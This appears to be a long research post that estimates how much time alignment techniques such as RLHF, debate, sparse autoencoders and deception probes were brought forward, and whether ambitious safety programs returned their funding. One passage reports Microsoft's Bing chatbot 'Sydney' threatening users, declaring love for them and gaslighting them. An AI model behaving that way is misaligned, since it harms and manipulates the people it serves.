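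The comparison most relevant to ChatGPT is between two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold to programmers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. The two versions may also have differed in their other training data, so the improvement may not be due to RLHF alone. Some of the answers text-davinci-002 imitated were ones that reviewers had rated highly, so the alternative to RLHF was partly a simpler way of using people's preferences.

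Average quality may also be the wrong test. One commenter guessed that RLHF did little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product based largely on the bad ones. Bing's chatbot seemed to be evidence for this.

#### Bing's Sydney

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself by its internal name, Sydney, became notorious for threatening users and declaring its love for them. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned an early GPT-4 on sample conversations and skipped RLHF. Habryka treated the episode as a test of his dispute with Christiano. He argued that if Gwern was right, imitation had produced an unviable product and RLHF was needed to make it viable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the chatbot.

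Gwern was right about the model. Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). It is less clear how that version had been trained, and two 2023 press reports listed in Gwern's *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* seem to conflict. Dotan and Seetharaman reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a chatbot based on GPT-4 without training it further. Duhigg wrote in the *New Yorker* that Microsoft did use RLHF, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. Both could be true if most of the RLHF came after the launch. In March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, described an update that included models trained with RLHF, which fits that sequence and Habryka's prediction.

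Even if Microsoft did skip RLHF at first, Sydney is a poor test of imitation. In an April 2026 interview with Latent Space, a technology podcast, Parakhin said that his team had worked hard to give Sydney a slightly edgy personality because this drew people in. The first version ran on a model Microsoft had built with Nvidia, and users were already complaining that it gaslighted them. Some of the behaviour people blamed on missing RLHF was therefore deliberate, or at least older than GPT-4.

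Sydney could also search the web, where it found articles about its own outbursts. It often repeated itself. One commenter said text-davinci-002 didn't do this, although that model hadn't had RLHF either. This suggests that Microsoft had done the imitation training badly.

The product was still viable. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and, as Fortune reported, opened the chatbot to everyone in March. The episode is decent evidence that rushing the last stage of training causes problems, but only weak evidence that RLHF was the only way to prevent them.

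### Whether others would have built it

Christiano's best candidate for an alternative inventor was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought he would have moved to language models after GPT-3 even without RLHF. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman was also motivated by safety. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at other organisations with no close link to Christiano.

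Later adoption can't settle whether RLHF would have arrived anyway, because every company that has used it since ChatGPT could learn from OpenAI's papers and example. Older work is better evidence. The summarising system that Böhm and co-authors built in 2019 shows that at least one other group working on language had thought of the central idea. But there is no sign that their work would soon have led to a general assistant.

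Demand was also slow to become apparent. Habryka recalled, though he wasn't certain, that Christiano had once argued that more companies would already be working on RLHF if it removed an important obstacle to selling language models. ChatGPT's success counts against that argument. It also makes a very long delay less likely, since any company with a popular but badly behaved chatbot would have looked for something like RLHF.

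The evidence suggests that RLHF for language models arrived six months to two years earlier than it otherwise would have. If, for example, there is a 50 percent chance that the gain was six months, 30 percent that it was one year and 20 percent that it was two, the average gain is 0.95 years. This doesn't necessarily bring powerful AI forward by a year, because companies without RLHF would have sold models trained by imitation for most of that time, and RLHF was only one of many things that affected the pace of AI.

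#### Whether ChatGPT started the race

Habryka's larger estimate also depends on ChatGPT having started the race between Microsoft and Google. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, in the summer of 2022 OpenAI showed Microsoft a model much more powerful than GPT-3.5, which prompted Microsoft to look for ways to build it into Bing. Simon Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* points to a forum post from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, in which a user in India described a misbehaving preview of Sydney. Microsoft would therefore probably have launched an AI search engine in 2023 even without ChatGPT.

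Christiano expected that GPT-4's release would have set off the surge of public interest if ChatGPT hadn't. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the surge forward by about 15 weeks at most. The effect on powerful AI would be smaller, because researchers were already making progress during those weeks. Habryka's range of 8 to 16 weeks therefore looks too high, unless the way ChatGPT arrived made the race permanently more intense, which remains possible. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, the fastest growth they could recall for a consumer internet application, and Bing might not have had the same effect on Google.

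### Work that came too early

Christiano thought the most convincing argument against the value of his work was about timing, not harm. Most of the research that built on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. The researchers could instead have worked on methods that suited small models until others took up the problem.

Christiano had expected debate and the splitting of tasks to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He later judged that he had been wrong by a factor of about 100. If the largest models grew fourfold every year, closing that gap would take a little over three years. A team that finished its method on his original schedule would have had to wait that long for models large enough to give interesting results.

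Debate fits this pattern. OpenAI proposed it in 2018, but Google DeepMind did not run the full training procedure until 2026. $M$ was so late that even a slow competitor might have invented debate in time. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, which used GPT-3 to summarise books in pieces, was also early, since later models could read a whole novel at once.

Early work on these methods still had some value where it didn't depend on model size. Barnes and Christiano found the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020 using human debaters, so theorists could start on it years before anyone had good artificial debaters. RLHF looked premature after Christiano's first attempt with a language model in 2017, but the people who returned to it in 2018 had a working method by the time GPT-3 had customers. Waiting for larger models would have saved some effort on RLHF but lost much of the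 time gained.

A program can reduce the risk of starting too early by testing an idea with people instead of models, as the debate researchers did, or by measuring whether results improve with size across several existing models. If they don't, it makes sense to write up the theory and set a date for trying again.

### Time gained by each technique

The ranges below are rough judgments based on earlier work and known competitors. They apply to the program's own contribution, such as using sparse autoencoders on language models, not to the older method behind it. "None yet" means the technique hasn't reached ordinary use.

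| Technique | Time gained | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for language models | 6 months to 2 years | Another group trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019, but general assistants came later |
| Splitting long tasks | 0 to 1 year | Others already summarised long documents in stages |
| Feedback on reasoning steps | 0 to 1 year | Researchers had trained on intermediate steps before, and companies wanted better mathematics |
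| Model-written critiques | 6 months to 1 year | Companies needed help checking code, but the known training work came from alignment teams |
| Constitutional AI and model graders | 3 months to 1 year | Human labels were expensive, so companies had a strong reason to replace them once RLHF existed |
| Debate | None yet; perhaps several years for the theory | It had no obvious competitor, but models weren't ready |
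| Activation steering | 0 to 6 months | Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in the same year |
| Truth and deception probes | 0 to 1 year | Probes dated from 2016, and others were training them on true and false statements by 2023 |
| Misuse probes in products | 0 to 3 months | Google wanted a cheap filter and could label examples |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | 1 to 3 years | The mathematics was old, but the known inventors were all responding to the theory of superposition |
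| AI-assisted formal verification | 0 to 3 months | Proof checkers, AI provers and paying users all came from elsewhere |
| ARIA's mathematical theory and platform | None yet | Few others were building them, but nobody has put them into a product |

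## Calculating what a program returned

A technique that arrived a year early may still have been worth less than the program that produced it cost. Time gained is one of five numbers needed to find out:

$$R = \frac{s\,t\,v-h}{c}$$

Here $R$ is the return, $s$ is the program's share of the credit, $t$ is the time gained in years, $v$ is what the technique is worth per year, $h$ is the harm the program did, and $c$ is its cost. A return of 1 means the program produced as much value as it cost. If it produced several techniques, we add up $s\,t\,v$ for all of them before subtracting the harm.

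The yearly value $v$ can be hard to determine because use usually grows. Suppose a technique is worth $100 million in its first year, $200 million in its second and $300 million in every later year. Without the program, it would have followed the same path one year later. The program then adds $100 million in each of the first three years, or $300 million in total, so $v$ is the final yearly figure. But a delayed technique often catches up. If this one would have been worth $200 million in the second year and $300 million in the third even without the program, the program adds only the first year's $100 million.

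Credit belongs to the people without whom the technique would have come later. If a rival would eventually have invented it, the delay $t$ is already shorter, so also crediting the rival would count the same fact twice.

### What the programs cost

#### Grants

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that counts risks from advanced AI among its focus areas, has published the amounts of many of its grants.

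| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million (2017) | $30 million |
| MIRI | $500,000 (2016), $3.75 million (2017), $2.65 million (2019), $7.70 million (2020) | $14.6 million |
| Ought | $525,000 (2018), $1 million (2019), $1.59 million (2020) | $3.1 million |
| ARC | $265,000 and $1.25 million (both 2022) | $1.5 million |

Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI does not measure what RLHF cost to develop. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership that put its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI in general, and OpenAI also had significant income from other sources.

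The grants to MIRI also covered only part of its costs. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to pay for roughly 60 percent of its budget in 2020 and 2021, which implies total spending of about $7.3 million a year. The amounts also don't show how valuable Open Philanthropy thought the research was. Open Philanthropy (2017) made its first grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" and had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. For the 2019 and 2020 grants, a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

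Adding up public records can count the same money twice. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6.24 million that is already included in the $7.70 million in the table, so adding the two would give a false total of $13.9 million. The 2020 grant to Ought is also listed twice, in full in Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) and in part, as $1.33 million, in Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020).

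Open Philanthropy's two grants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) were for general support, and ARC also housed the evaluation team that became METR, so the theory program may have received only part of the money. ARC reported awarding $274,000 in its 2022 contest for ideas on ELK. It received 197 proposals, gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and paid $1,000 each for 24 honourable mentions. The total doesn't include the time entrants spent, and most proposals earned nothing. The prize money may also overlap with other money given to ARC, so adding it to the grants could count some of it twice.

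ARIA's £59 million is a budget for a program that is still running, so it can't yet serve as a final cost.

#### Spending inside companies

Much of the work on RLHF, model-written critiques, constitutional AI and sparse autoencoders was done at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and there is no public account of what it cost. Labels and computing were cheap in the early RLHF experiments, so researchers' salaries were surely the main expense.

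Promised funding can't substitute for figures on what a program actually received. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team never received anything close to this. He relied on half a dozen anonymous sources, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

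OpenAI also launched a $10 million programme for outside researchers, described in *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Its partner was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so the $10 million doesn't measure OpenAI's own spending.

Anthropic disclosed somewhat more in September 2026, when it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, and research led by AI took about 12 percent. But Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research.

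This share cannot be reliably converted into dollars. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's 2025 spending on computing and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, 6 percent of which is about $440 million. But the percentage covers one week of research computing in 2026, while the dollar figure covers all of the company's computing in 2025. Neither figure separates ambitious alignment research from routine safety work.

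*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead estimates the share of each company's publications that concern safety, using a language model to sort them by title. That share can show a change in emphasis, but it doesn't measure spending, because a paper can cost a few thousand dollars or many millions. It also leaves out unpublished work.

### Choosing a currency

Value, harm and cost must be in the same unit before anyone can subtract or divide them. Revenue is a reasonable measure for a company that wants to make money from a technique, but not for a safety funder, which is paying to reduce risk. Open Philanthropy planned to decide whether to renew its OpenAI grant based on whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risks from AI and whether the partnership was helping to make it one, rather than on OpenAI's sales.

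Revenue can even count against a program. Christiano's critics charged that RLHF's commercial success brought dangerous AI closer. If they are right, the sales that a company would enter under $v$ helped cause a result that a safety funder has to enter under $h$.

A funder can put a dollar value on reduced risk by estimating what the same reduction would have cost through its next-best grant. If a technique reduces risk each year by as much as $10 million more of safety research would, it is worth $10 million a year to the funder, even if companies earn $1 billion a year from it. Nobody can measure these reductions well, so $v$ will still be partly a guess, but the funder at least has to make the same kind of guess about both options.

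If Ought's stake in Elicit pays out and Ought spends the money on safety, a safety funder can count that money as a return, valued at what the same sum would achieve as a grant. A public agency such as ARIA may care about economic growth as well as safety. It should calculate the two returns separately, because a single total could hide a loss on safety behind a commercial gain.

### A worked example with invented figures

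Suppose a funder pays for five ambitious programs at $20 million each. Four produce nothing useful. The fifth produces a technique worth $300 million a year in the funder's own currency, brings it forward by one year, and deserves half the credit. All these figures are invented. The benefit, in millions of dollars, is

$$0.5 \times 1 \times 300 = 150$$

That is 7.5 times what the successful program cost, but only 1.5 times the cost of all five.

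| Time gained | Harm | Net benefit | Return on the successful program | Return on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | $150 million | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | None | $37.5 million | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| 1 year | $50 million | $100 million | 5 | 1 |
| 1 year | $150 million | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | $200 million | −$50 million | −2.5 | −0.5 |

If the five programs caused no harm, together they break even at eight months of time gained. The estimate for RLHF ranges from six months to two years, so a set of programs like this one could show a net loss or a net gain depending only on where in that range the true figure falls.

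#### Where the sign flips

If the time gained is a year, the programs fail to recover their cost once the harm exceeds $50 million, and the return turns negative once the harm exceeds $150 million. If the time gained is only three months, the return turns negative once the harm exceeds $37.5 million.

To apply this to the charge that a program sped up dangerous AI, a funder has to put a price on each day. Suppose it would pay $5 million, again an invented figure, to stop powerful AI from arriving one day sooner. A speedup of 30 days would then cancel the $150 million benefit. For RLHF, Christiano's view implied a speedup of perhaps one to three days, and Habryka's implied at least four to eight weeks. A program with a $150 million benefit would clearly have done good on the first estimate, and would have roughly broken even or done serious harm on the second.

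Harm can also build up with use, just as the benefit does. If a technique does harm worth $w$ in each year of use, the same time gained and share of credit apply to both, and the top of the formula becomes

$$s\,t\,(v-w)$$

This is positive whenever $v$ is larger than $w$, whatever $s$ and $t$ are. If others deserve most of the credit, or would soon have built the technique anyway, the harm and the benefit therefore shrink in the same proportion.

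#### How uncertain the answer is

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the share of credit, the time gained and the yearly value could each be half or double the figures in the example, the return on all five programs could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 12. The extremes are unlikely because all three errors would have to be in the same direction, but the inputs are far too uncertain to justify a single figure such as 1.5.

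It can be more useful to run the formula backwards and calculate what a technique would have to be worth to justify its funding. Truth and deception probes have a documented link to ARC's work on ELK, which may have brought them forward by up to a year. Assuming it brought them forward by six months and deserves half the credit, the $1.5 million in grants to ARC would break even on probes alone if the reduction in risk from probes were worth about $6 million a year. If ARC's true costs were five times as high, the figure would be $30 million a year. That value is hard to argue for while the probes remain mostly a research tool, although ARC was paying for a chance at solving ELK, not for probes.

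### Errors that inflate the result

#### Counting only the successes

Someone who starts with a popular technique and looks up what it cost will always find a program that produced something, and will miss the ones that failed. In the worked example, this mistake accounts for the whole difference between 7.5 and 1.5. The funder couldn't have known in advance which program would succeed, so the calculation should include the cost of the other four. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to invest a lot in this area for a relatively small chance of a very large impact, so spending on failed programs is a normal part of its approach.

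An evaluator who starts with the techniques now in ordinary use can easily miss a whole program. RLHF, sparse autoencoders and the other techniques have no documented origin in MIRI's search for a deeper theory of intelligence, so that evaluator would never come across the $14.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI.

The fairest calculation counts every program the funder backed for similar reasons over the same period, including forgotten ones. Programs that are still running need a date beside their result, because a later by-product could change it.

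#### Giving several programs the same credit

Christiano's preference-learning research, Irving's work towards debate and OpenAI's product team all contributed to RLHF for language models. If each were credited with half, the total would be 150 percent. The shares have to add up to no more than 100 percent, including those of outsiders such as Akrour's team, whose approach Christiano built on.

The ELK contest produced a small real example of how to divide credit. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, David Dalrymple, who later ran ARIA's programme, estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his prize-winning idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25 percent of the prize, based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It imagines the contributors arriving in every possible order and averages what each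 one adds:

| Order | Dalrymple adds | Viteri adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, then Viteri | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Viteri, then Dalrymple | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Without Dalrymple there would have been no idea to reward, so Viteri adds nothing when he is counted first. The method guarantees that the shares add up to the whole, but it requires an estimate of what every combination of contributors would have achieved. That means one difficult guess for two people, but it would mean about a thousand for ten programs and companies.

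Funders can make the same mistake. Suppose one paid $12 million towards the successful program in the example and another paid $8 million. If each divides the full $150 million benefit by its own grant, they will report returns of 12.5 and 18.75, although the program returned 7.5 times its total cost of $20 million.

#### Treating a planned step as a windfall

The original forecast of a program's value may already include a planned first step, so adding that step's value as a by-product would count it twice.

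Grant descriptions can show what a funder expected. When Open Philanthropy first funded ARC, it described ARC as developing strategies that industry could adopt today and scale to future systems, and it described its second grant in similar terms. If AI companies had taken up a method from ARC's theory, that would have been a planned result. Few funders separate planned results from bonuses as clearly as Open Philanthropy did when it first funded Ought in 2018. It wrote that it would treat a significant number of academic papers as a bonus, not part of the basic case for the grant.

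An evaluator can avoid the problem by ignoring the original forecast and adding up everything the program produced, counting each result once. Whether a step was planned then does not affect the return, though it still matters when judging how well the funder predicted the result.

#### Ignoring what the researchers would otherwise have done

The amount of a grant includes a researcher's salary but not the value of the work they would otherwise have done. If the people in the five programs would have achieved a return of 2 on incremental safety research with the same money, the funder gave up $50 million in value by choosing the ambitious programs, which returned 1.5.

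Valuing a technique by the funder's next-best grant doesn't fully solve this, because that grant might have gone to less able people. The real alternative was for these particular researchers to work on something else. Christiano thought the people who built on RLHF too early could have developed methods suited to small models. If some of the researchers would otherwise have worked on making AI more powerful, which a safety funder could consider worse than nothing, keeping them on alignment was a benefit even in the four programs that produced no technique.

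## Whether past by-products justify funding the next ambitious program

Even a good return on past programs doesn't tell a funder whether to pay for a new one. Someone who wants to use the past record to support the next grant needs three premises:

1. Past ambitious programs produced useful techniques.
2. Funders could not have got those techniques as cheaply by paying for them directly.
3. Future programs will resemble past ones.

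If all three are true, a funder should count a program's likely by-products as well as its chance of solving alignment.

### Testing the premises

Ambitious programs have produced useful techniques, but not reliably. RLHF and sparse autoencoders for language models are now in ordinary use, but debate and ELK have led mostly to more research, and MIRI's program has no documented by-product of this kind. Christiano planned RLHF as a first step, so it shows that the early stages of a program can be useful, but it is weaker evidence that a program will produce something nobody planned.

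Whether it would have been as cheap to fund a by-product directly depends on the technique. Sparse autoencoders are the best case for the ambitious programs, because before the theory of superposition, a funder had little reason to pay for a dictionary many times larger than a model's layer. A funder could have paid for RLHF alone, but most researchers thought it impractical at the time, so few people outside Christiano's program would have asked for it. That argument fails for the misuse probes in Gemini and for verified cryptography, because Google, Microsoft and the Ethereum Foundation wanted them and paid for them.

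The assumption that future programs will resemble past ones is the weakest of the three. In 2017 a small team could spend years on training language models from human preferences with little competition. AI companies now have large research staffs and a commercial reason to look for anything that makes models more useful or easier to control. They would therefore probably soon develop any by-product they want without a new program. A new program may still produce work with no obvious commercial use, such as the theory of debate, much earlier than it would otherwise appear, but that work is also slow to reach ordinary use.

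A funder also has to decide which past program the new one resembles. A proposal to build something and test it on real models within a year is closer to Christiano's early work than to MIRI's, and its by-products are easier to predict.

### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy funded several of these programs, and in *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that it was open to supporting work with a more than 90 percent chance of failing, as long as the expected value was high enough. He compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally good.

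Karnofsky's examples of hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on farming in poor countries, which many people believe started the Green Revolution. Another is Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. A history of the pill calls this research crucial and credits her as its only funder. A funder who backed one such project and many failures could still have done very well.

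This is a good argument for paying for a small chance of solving alignment, but a weaker one for counting by-products, because in both examples the funders got roughly what they paid for. McCormick paid for research on a contraceptive and got one. A set of grants that produced only by-products would need at least one as valuable as a hit. RLHF may be that valuable commercially, but people still disagree about whether it made AI safer.

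Famous successes also can't show how often such bets succeed. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to have it done. A funder needs such a count before it can estimate the next program's chance of success.

Karnofsky also warned against funding work that would suit another funder, since the grant might only make the work happen slightly sooner. That warning applies to any by-product that an AI company would gladly fund with its own money.

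### Whether a funder could buy the by-product directly

Critics can object that a funder who wants a cheap way to monitor models should pay someone to develop one. The usual reply is that nobody can commission a technique before someone has thought of it. Researchers made a similar point in the debate over pragmatic interpretability. The best measurements of how often research proves useful for something other than its original purpose come from medicine.

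#### Patents from medical research

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studies grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH may give more money to fields that already look promising, so comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones could mislead. The paper therefore uses the NIH's funding cutoffs. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so luck largely determines how many of a field's applications near the cutoff get funded.

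Suppose a field has eight grant applications close to the cutoff and expects to win four. If it wins six, the two extra grants are a windfall of about $3.2 million at the average grant size. The researchers tested whether fields with larger windfalls later led to more patents by companies. They traced each grant to the papers it paid for and then to the patents that cited those papers, whatever disease the patents were for. They also counted patents that drew on closely related research, to check whether public money was merely replacing private spending.

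An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more company patents. The standard error was 1.4, so the true figure could be close to zero or as high as five. A comparison that didn't rely on windfalls gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it is more open to bias.

The same $10 million produced 1.4 more patents for the disease it was meant for and 2.2 more for other diseases. (The two figures don't add up to 2.7 because the researchers estimated them separately.) Someone who looked only at the intended disease would have missed over half of the patents. Azoulay and colleagues explain this partly by the kind of question the NIH funds. For example, its cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos, and the results could also help researchers studying how tissue regrows.

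Insisting on applied research may not help much either. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a review of more than 365,000 grants that found no significant difference in how often basic and applied research helped generate patents.

These results support the reply that funders can't plan all the uses of research, but they don't show that ambitious programs have more unplanned uses than modest ones. The NIH mostly pays for ordinary research projects, and those projects produced the patents. A direct grant for better monitoring would have by-products too, so a funder who counts them for the ambitious program has to count them for the alternative.

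### What the Space Race returned

NASA's race to the Moon more closely resembles an ambitious alignment program, since it had one very difficult goal. NASA's share of the US federal budget peaked at 4.4 percent in 1966. Politicians often cite the Moon race as proof that such projects pay for themselves through new technology.

In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested this claim using manufacturing data from 1947 to 1992. NASA gave contracts to firms that were already strong, so growth near its contractors might have happened without it. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out what a space program needs. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had relevant skills, and compared how those industries and others grew before and after the space race began.

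The favoured industries grew by about 35 to 50 percent relative to others. But in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said the benefits didn't spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Firms hired more people and produced more, but showed little sign of becoming more productive, even by the early 1990s. Each dollar of spending raised output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, puts the typical figure for government spending at 60 to 80 cents.

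The 30-cent figure is less certain than the finding of no local technological spillovers. In an earlier version of the study, Kantor and Whalley (2023) put the increase at about $1.60 per dollar, but they also found no such spillovers. They warned that they might have missed some benefits because they left out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, as well as any effects abroad or outside manufacturing.

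Other public research seems to have had much higher returns. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) studied changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140 to 210 percent on nondefense research. One large mission could still have a poor return despite that high average. Kantor thinks the Space Race had few spillovers because it combined existing ideas for one purpose and added little basic knowledge.

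#### What carries over to alignment

NASA's lack of spillovers is weak evidence of how far alignment techniques will spread. NASA spent most of its money on contractors who built hardware, and in 1965 only 1.7 percent of the people working on its programs were at universities. Alignment researchers mainly produce papers and code, which people anywhere can copy. Kantor says the Moon program combined existing ideas for one purpose. RLHF did much the same, yet it spread quickly because a language-model company could follow the published procedure.

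The NIH study is a better guide to how by-products arise. Work on a general question, such as how networks store more concepts than they have neurons, can be useful to people with many different goals if they can read it. But the NIH results are averages over thousands of grants in a field with an established industry ready to use the research. A funder choosing among a handful of alignment programs can't expect results close to the average. The study also measured the effect of slightly increasing funding for existing fields, which may differ from the effect of starting a new one.

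Neither study measured anything comparable to a reduction in AI risk. More patents and higher output usually count as benefits, but faster adoption of an alignment technique can also bring dangerous AI closer.

Whalley's advice applies most directly here: people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it, not by the spillovers they hope for. A funder that wouldn't pay anything for a small chance of solving alignment should be suspicious of a proposal whose justification depends on by-products.

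### The pull of a large aim

Another argument for ambitious programs is that they attract people who wouldn't join a smaller project. Irving, for example, took up RLHF as a step towards debate, and might not have been interested in a grant to improve automatic summaries. The team he started made RLHF work for language models.

Kantor and Whalley's study of the Space Race offers some support for the claim that a large aim attracts people. They found that inventors in space industries moved towards places already suited to space work. But those places were also receiving a great deal of money, so the study can't show whether the inventors were drawn by the goal of reaching the Moon or by the jobs. Recruits also leave other projects to join, so attracting them is a benefit only if they do more good there than they would have done elsewhere.

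### Hindsight and programs that never end

Almost any group of able researchers will produce something useful in ten years, so if any useful result justifies the money, almost no program can fail. Written forecasts are the best protection against justifying a program in hindsight. The ELK report listed in advance what the work would be worth if it fell short, so a funder can compare that list with what happened.

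A more serious danger is that the promise of by-products keeps a failing program going. Its leaders can admit that they have made no progress on alignment and still ask for three more years of funding because something useful may turn up, a claim nobody can refute while the program is running.

Some teams have stopped anyway. ARIA ended its machine learning track before spending the money for it, and Google DeepMind dropped its steering vectors once better-written prompts worked as well as they did. These cases show that the danger is avoidable, but both organisations had other projects to move their staff and money to. Stopping would be much harder for a small non-profit with a single research agenda.

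Funders can also stop too readily. A strict stopping rule might have ended work on RLHF for language models after Christiano's unpromising first attempt, only a year before a larger team took it up.

### Paying for results afterwards

Retroactive funding avoids some of these problems by paying for work once people can see what it achieved. According to Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, the principle is that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Researchers need salaries in the meantime, so investors can pay for the work in return for a share of any later reward. P2P Foundation's *Optimism* describes one scheme whose designers always intended to combine retroactive funding with such investment.

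*Impact Markets* explains why a charitable funder and an investor might both gain if the funder buys successes from the investor. Suppose each project costs $1 million and a successful one is worth $5 million. A funder who picks a winner a quarter of the time spends $4 million per success on average, while an investor who picks a winner half the time spends $2 million. If the funder buys a success from the investor for $3 million, the funder saves $1 million and the investor earns $1 million. The price has to cover the investor's failures, so investors will soon stop participating if the funder pays only what the successful project cost.

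Actual retroactive funding schemes have been small by the standards of AI research. Kuhn reported that Christiano, who also helped invent this form of funding, and Katja Grace once bought half the credit for Kuhn's review of research on donation matching. In the first round of the Optimism scheme, 22 judges awarded $1 million to 58 projects, according to *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*. The method has since spread to other cryptocurrency projects. In *Retroactive Funding*, Owocki (2026) is enthusiastic about it but lists three unsolved problems: it favours established projects, the judging can be poor, and the money arrives late.

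#### How it changes incentives

Retroactive funding pays only for by-products that a program has delivered, so a failing program loses much of the protection it got from promising them. But it also draws researchers towards work whose value people will soon recognize. An investor might have paid for RLHF and then refused to pay for amplification, even though amplification was why Christiano wanted RLHF. Retroactive funding is therefore better at producing by-products than at supporting the aims that led to them.

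It can also reward recklessness. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that investors profit if a risky project turns out well but pay nothing if it does harm. One commenter replying to Denis, who was helping to build such a market, imagined a harmful project with a 10 percent chance of turning out well and earning $1 million. Its shares would initially be worth $100,000, so investors would want to fund it even if it would do $1 million of damage in the other 90 percent of cases, for an average net harm of $800,000.

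Denis's team answered that funders should reward only projects that looked beneficial before they began, and that the team could remove dangerous projects from its market. Others suggested making each project put down a deposit, which it would lose if it did harm. In the example, a deposit of more than about $111,000 would eliminate the expected profit, but large deposits would also discourage good projects that carry some risk. Another proposal was compulsory insurance, which would have to start before the project because nobody will insure against damage that has already happened.

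The harm done by AI research is especially hard to judge. A commenter on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* expected existing designs for retroactive funding markets to make the alignment problem worse, because they would reward general progress in AI. RLHF shows how this could happen. In early 2023 a funder could easily see that RLHF had made chatbots more useful, but Christiano and Habryka disagreed widely about how much it had sped up dangerous AI. Retroactive payment is safer for results with visible benefits and little potential for harm, such as a verified cryptography library.

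### A checklist for funders

The evidence supports giving by-products some weight in a grant decision, but less than their fame suggests. A funder considering an ambitious program can ask for four things before paying:

1. **Intermediate products named in advance.** The researchers should say what they expect to produce even if the main aim fails, who would use it, and by what date. "Better understanding of neural networks" is too vague to check. "A free set of features for an open model, which two outside groups have used within 18 months" is specific enough. The funder should keep the list and record surprises separately, which will also help it to predict the by-products of later programs.

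2. **Open release.** The NIH's money reached other diseases through published papers, and outside researchers could study sparse autoencoders cheaply because Google DeepMind gave away Gemma Scope. The grant should require papers, code and negative results to be public by default. If a result might speed up dangerous AI or help attackers, someone outside the team should review it first.

3. **A stopping rule.** The funder and the researchers should agree on a date and on what progress towards the original aim would justify continuing. An unexpected by-product can earn a new grant of its own, but it shouldn't extend the old one. If the idea is sound but current models are too weak for it, as happened with debate, they should also agree on what models would have to do before the team tries again.

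4. **A comparison with the best direct grant.** Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later*, discussed where Open Philanthropy should set the bar for recommending a grant. For an ambitious program, the bar should be the best available grant for incremental safety work, including that grant's own by-products.

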